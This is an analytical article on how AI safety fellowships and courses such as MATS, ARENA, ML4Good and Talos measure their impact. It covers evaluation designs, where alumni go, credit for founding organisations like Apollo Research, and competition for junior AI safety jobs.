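Applicants accepted to an AI safety fellowship could do better than those who narrowly missed out, even if the fellowship taught them nothing, because rejection discourages people or because employers are impressed by the fellowship's name on a CV. ARENA's staff conceded the second possibility when discussing their own unpublished comparison. Comparing accepted applicants with near misses shows whether acceptance made a difference to people near the cutoff, but explaining that difference requires further evidence.

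Reusing the applications also raises a question of consent, because people submitted them to win a place rather than for research on their careers. The auditor says a programme would need either new consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in the research, and should replace names with codes and report nothing about individuals. Asking for consent could bring back the non-response problem, since rejected applicants who work in unrelated jobs may be the least willing to agree. A consent box on future application forms would avoid most of this problem, because applicants would decide whether to tick it before they knew the result.

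### The replies from MATS and others

Kidd answered that MATS mainly aims to get strong people into AI safety faster, and does not claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. In the *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Kidd's point is a fair objection to counting who is employed after 18 months, because that count treats someone who started work in month 3 the same as someone who started in month 15. A comparison group could still help measure the difference in speed because, as the auditor replied, the time it takes to find a first job can be observed for near misses too.

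Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder, had carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS without publishing them, and that its staff might judge such work better than an outsider could. Technical people disagree about which safety research is useful, so counting jobs and papers may miss what matters. Critics answered that choosing between grants is not the same as measuring an effect, and that applicants and other donors cannot learn from unpublished reports. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be best, and said he would fund one himself if that were not an obvious conflict of interest.

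The sharpest disagreement was about randomising admissions. One commenter suggested that MATS use a lottery to choose among its best applicants for a single round, then follow both those admitted and those turned away for several years. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that MATS can't spare a cohort for an experiment when AI may be only a few years from matching human abilities. Others thought a lottery would be unfair to the strongest applicants. Its defenders replied that the ranking among the best applicants is mostly noise, and that a lottery cheats nobody if its rules are public from the start.

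Kidd's point about mentors is a good one for MATS, but it does not apply to a course such as ARENA or ML4Good, where staff choose the participants. The auditor replied that his argument from urgency does not apply to the near-miss design, which uses old records and disrupts nobody, and this seems right. The commenter who had suggested the lottery worried that a programme could run the analysis privately and publish it only if the result was good, so the programme should publish the outcome it will measure and its method before running the analysis.

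Someone who had worked on ML4Good's admissions raised a harder objection. They wrote that a camp of 15 is really for the three best participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that comparing applicants near the admission threshold does not measure the camp's effect on those three. Another commenter also suggested that a few people may account for much of a programme's impact, and the auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The auditor may be right, but this is a guess that the near-miss design cannot test. The design can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

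The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment it had previously used only in a funding application, so the 2023 count of 36 participants is no longer its only published outcome data. ML4Good says that the assessment includes a response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome, and that it chose its measures before sending the alumni survey. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include rejected applicants or another control when it evaluates its next cohort.

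## How alumni divide between research, policy, new organisations and other work

Most programmes publish a single share of alumni who work in AI safety and don't divide it by kind of work. In the table, "not published" means the organisation gave no share for that group. Each row uses its own definition of AI safety work, so an average across rows would be meaningless. MATS has three rows because it has released three sets of figures.

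| Programme | People counted | Method | Time since programme | AI safety overall | Academia | Policy | Founded an organisation | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, camps 4–6 | 101 participants | Publication search | Over a year | Not published (48% had published on AI or AI safety) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | 342 offered a place | Profiles and survey | About two years | 36% | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
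| ARENA 4.0–8.0 | 143 who finished | Exit survey | Last day | 15% had a confirmed post | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| ML4Good, first two camps | 36 participants | Organisers' count | About a year or less | 44% "highly involved" | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| LASR Labs | Not published | Not published | Not published | 90% | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
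| Pivotal | 129 alumni | Not published | Varies | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Talos | 83 alumni | Not published | Up to three years | 70% | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| MATS, cohorts up to summer 2023 | 72 who replied | Survey | About six months to two years | 78% | Not published | Not published | Not published | 1.4% on capabilities |
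| MATS, 2024 extension | 18 who replied, of 36 | Survey | About five months | 61% full-time, 22% partly | 22%, all PhDs | Not published | Not published | 17% had no job |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | Not published | Not published | Varies | 80% | Not published | Not published | 10% | Not published |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | 647 profiles | LinkedIn | Varies | About 80% | Not published | Not published | Not published | 4.5% at frontier labs, outside safety teams |

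The policy column has no figures, even for Talos Network, which trains people for policy jobs. Talos counts AI policy and AI safety roles together, so its 70% figure could include technical researchers at UK AISI as well as officials in Brussels.

Some organisations probably have the missing figures. BlueDot staff looked up the whole cohort for *2022 AI alignment course impact*, so they must have seen what many of the 123 people in the field were doing. Clay divided his results a little further in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that most alumni in AI safety worked for non-profits. But non-profits can include technical research groups, think tanks and bootcamps, so this doesn't show what the alumni do.

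### Doctoral students and other academics

Alumni at universities may or may not still work on AI safety. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, two graduate students, one at Oxford and one at Imperial College London, were developing research from the fellowship. A postdoc did research unrelated to alignment but still thought about alignment in their spare time. All three might look like academics in technical fields on LinkedIn.

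A PhD on AI safety outside Europe does not count as European academia. Pivotal says its alumni have started PhDs at Oxford, EPFL, Max Planck and Stanford. Alumni at Stanford fall outside the category, even if they work on AI safety. Pivotal does not say how many alumni are at each institution or what they study, so the list can't be used to calculate the share of alumni in European academia.

Programmes also count doctoral students differently. ARENA has counted some doctoral places as confirmed positions, while Pivotal lists PhDs separately from jobs. LASR may include doctoral researchers in its 90%, and PrincInt counts places at universities among its 73 "placed" alumni. BlueDot would include a student who worked on safety roughly full-time, but presumably not one who spent a day a week on it.

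About 15 of the 72 respondents to the MATS survey fell outside its categories for alignment and capabilities work. This group could include people who returned to unrelated research, and presumably includes the postdoc.

Academic posts are often temporary too. One respondent planned to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team that deliberately builds flawed models to study them. Whether a count of alumni recorded this person as a doctoral student or a frontier lab employee would depend on whether it was taken a few months earlier or later. Alumni can also influence a university without changing jobs. Another respondent had interested more people at theirs in alignment, and their adviser was going to offer a course on safety the following semester.

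### EU institutions, governments and think tanks

Because no programme publishes a policy share, the closest available comparison is between the employers they name.

| Employer | Named by Talos | Named by technical or mixed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | European Commission, including the AI Office | AI Office (ML4Good and LASR) |
| National governments and parliaments, except UK AISI | National parliaments | US AI Safety Institute (ERA) |
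| UK AISI | Yes | ML4Good, LASR, ERA, Pivotal, BlueDot and MATS |
| Think tanks | CEPS, RAND Europe and more than a dozen others | GovAI and RAND (ERA); GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Pivotal) |

UK AISI comes up often because it hires technical researchers. An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities there is a government employee, but does much the same work as an engineer at Apollo Research. Counting such engineers under policy would make technical programmes seem to produce more policy staff than they do.

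Most people in the European AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe. A technical course could therefore prepare someone for that unit at least as well as a policy fellowship.

Talos Network asked donors to pay for placements "in a European institution". Nearly all of the 13 examples it gave are think tanks or other non-profits, and none is an EU body or a national government, so a reader who took "institution" to mean the Commission or the Parliament would overestimate how many fellows work there. In an earlier appeal, Talos Network said that some alumni held senior roles at leading Brussels think tanks. This is better evidence of where fellows settle, since a senior role is unlikely to be a placement.

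Technical programmes also produce people who want to go into policy. Many respondents to the MATS survey were considering government or policy work, and one already worked on AI policy in the US government. Another was thinking about governance because they saw a "huge lack of technical knowledge" there.

Employers may be reluctant to hire alumni for governance jobs without other experience. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They said candidates for governance jobs mostly lacked direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and they could not learn much of this by reading. This supports Talos's decision to place fellows with policy organisations, although fellows at a think tank learn only part of what they would in a ministry. Teichman held fewer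 interviews about governance than about technical work, and his findings may not apply to Brussels because his examples concern Congress and American agencies.

### Who can claim Apollo Research

AI Safety Camp and MATS both count Apollo Research, the London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, among their successes. The camp says both co-founders are alumni, and Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the fellowship.

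Anyone can check AI Safety Camp's claim about the founders' past against a list of participants, but the claim doesn't show that Apollo depended on the camp. An Apollo researcher has given some evidence of a larger effect, writing that the camp got them into the field, that no other formal programme at the time could have replaced it, and that their project there still influenced Apollo's work. But this is one employee's account of their own career, and it doesn't explain how Apollo began.

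Hobbhahn's claim is about what would have happened without MATS. He was in a good position to judge because he knew the people and the plans, but neither he nor an outsider could observe that outcome.

Both claims could be correct. Suppose the founders needed the camp to get into AI safety and MATS to turn their plans into an organisation. Apollo would not exist if either programme had been missing, so each would be responsible for one new organisation, and a funder who added these up would count two instead of one. If instead either programme would have been enough, closing only one would have made no difference. Each would then have an effect of zero when judged alone, and the sum would also be zero, even though closing both would have prevented Apollo.

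Apollo also employs alumni of other programmes. ERA, LASR and ARENA all name it as a destination, and AI Safety Camp lists four alumni employed there in addition to the two who founded it. Those six account for about a tenth of the camp's 57 known positions, so one successful organisation can noticeably improve a programme's results.

MATS's 10% figure for founders is a share of alumni, and several alumni can found one organisation together. AI Safety Camp counted at least 16 founders at ten organisations. At that ratio, a programme where 10% of alumni were founders would have produced about six organisations per 100 alumni. The figure also doesn't show how many of those organisations still exist.

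### Founders elsewhere in Europe

PRISM Eval, a Paris company that tests the safety of AI models, has a history similar to Apollo's. A founder told MATS that the fellowship had made the outcome much better and brought it forward by more than six months, and that "possibly" no version of it would have happened without the fellowship. Pivotal also names PRISM among the organisations its alumni founded, so the two programmes' lists overlap here too.

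The founder's answers are also not fully consistent, because MATS cannot have brought PRISM forward by six months if PRISM would never have existed without it. Respondents seem to have been allowed to select every effect they felt was relevant. Someone who organised two conferences reported that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more, though they may have meant one answer for each conference. It is safest to take such answers to mean that the programme helped a good deal, but that the founder could not specify exactly how.

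A founder of Cadenza Labs, which works on alignment, thought the organisation would probably not have existed in any form without MATS. A founder of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, said the effect of MATS was "very hard to say". The founder thought something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS had sped it up by more than a year. If that is right, MATS deserves credit for about a year of Timaeus's work rather than all of it.

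There is less evidence about AI Standards Lab, which grew out of an AI Safety Camp project, and about the think tank that an early Talos fellow co-founded. The available evidence doesn't include a founder's estimate of whether either organisation needed its programme.

### What happens to people who don't stay

Programmes know least about the people who leave AI safety. Surveys, LinkedIn profiles and lists of success stories tend to miss them. The people not counted in a figure such as 80% can also be in very different situations.

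Some alumni never entered the field. In BlueDot's 2022 cohort, 219 of the 342 people offered a place (64%) were not working roughly full-time on AI safety two years later. That figure is an upper limit on the share who had not entered the field, because it includes people who contributed part-time, were still students or had never turned up to the course.

Others worked in the field for a while and then left. Evidence about them is very sparse, because finding them requires looking people up at least twice. One possible case is a MATS survey respondent who said the programme had been slightly negative overall. It had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they wondered whether this was for the better. People can also leave research but stay in the field. One respondent was considering giving up technical research for grantmaking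 or helping to run a programme like MATS, which most definitions would still count as AI safety.

Some critics worry most about alumni moving to capabilities work. MATS published a share of 1.4% for this category, which represents one person. It first listed five alumni who had chosen the category, but removed two who had not finished the programme during the period studied. Two others had answered too late to be included in the statistics.

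The three also show how hard the category is to use. One clearly belonged in it, having worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage where a model learns from huge amounts of text. Another worked on both pretraining and alignment there. The third described their work as safety-boosting start-ups at an incubator, which sounds like the opposite of what critics fear.

Teichman found that frontier labs separate safety research from the engineering that puts safety measures into products, so you can't tell from an employer's name which of the two an alumnus does. The engineers have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, so their work contributes to both safety and product quality. Labs mostly fill these engineering posts from their own staff, which makes them hard to get straight out of a fellowship.

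A newer MATS survey, from 2025 with 123 respondents, does not settle how many alumni go to frontier labs. An analysis of the results puts 94% of respondents in one cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs. These can't both be shares of people by current employer unless nearly everyone had two employers or the categories overlap almost completely. The figures should not be used until MATS explains them.

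The last group is still looking for a job. One MATS respondent had been applying for any AI safety position that suited their constraints "for years now" and found short-term grants too stressful to live on. Someone in that position may do independent research between applications and count as working in the field. The 29% of respondents who worked independently probably included some who chose to and some who would rather have had a job.

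Even experienced people can find the search hard. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law and other professions described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* questions the encouragement career advisers give such people. It also questions whether the labour market sorts people well, since changing jobs is hard and a job board conveys little about who would be best for a role. If so, the people who give up and return to their old profession include some who have made a sensible decision and some who could have contributed a lot to AI safety.

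### The market for junior posts

The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research programmes in 2026 covers about 20 fellowships around the world and probably counts some people twice. If 80% of those fellows stayed in AI safety, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 positions in a single year, more than the roughly 1,100 estimated for the whole field in 2025. The gap may be smaller, because some fellows will return to a PhD or live on a grant, and some estimates of the field's size are higher. Still, most of the shares in the table come from people who looked for work before 2026, so it would be risky to expect the same results from the much larger groups now finishing.

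Competition is easier to measure for fellowships than for jobs. MATS had roughly 18 applicants per offer for summer 2026, and many research fellowships reportedly accept fewer than 3% of applicants. For jobs, the best evidence comes from the organisers of a new residency for people who want to run programmes or organisations instead of doing research. After speaking to about 30 senior people, they reported in April 2026 that research vacancies attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attracted five or fewer, even when hundreds of people applied. The organisers were recruiting for a programme meant to fix this imbalance, so they had a reason to stress it, but their account fits what employers told MATS.

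Employers told Teichman that they had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Money does not solve this quickly, because each senior person can mentor only a few juniors properly. Organisations therefore look for people who can work with little supervision, and a bad hire uses up a mentor's time. Employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust, which helps explain why fellowships lead to jobs. In the 2025 survey, 21 MATS alumni said a reference from their mentor had helped them, and 24 mentioned professional connections.

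It also puts alumni of short courses at a disadvantage. A week of classes is too short to show whether someone can do independent research, and some employers thought even a three-month fellowship was too short. Others suggested work trials of about four weeks, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Such trials might give bootcamp graduates a better chance to show what they can do without first winning a fellowship.

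Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more of it. Experienced engineers could see when AI-written code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it. This shift would favour people who can choose a research direction over those who can quickly run someone else's experiments, although employers still wanted fast experimenters at the time. When a reader asked how well the forecasts in MATS's 2024 report on the same subject had held up, Teichman replied that he had not formally checked but thought they had been roughly right about the direction of change.
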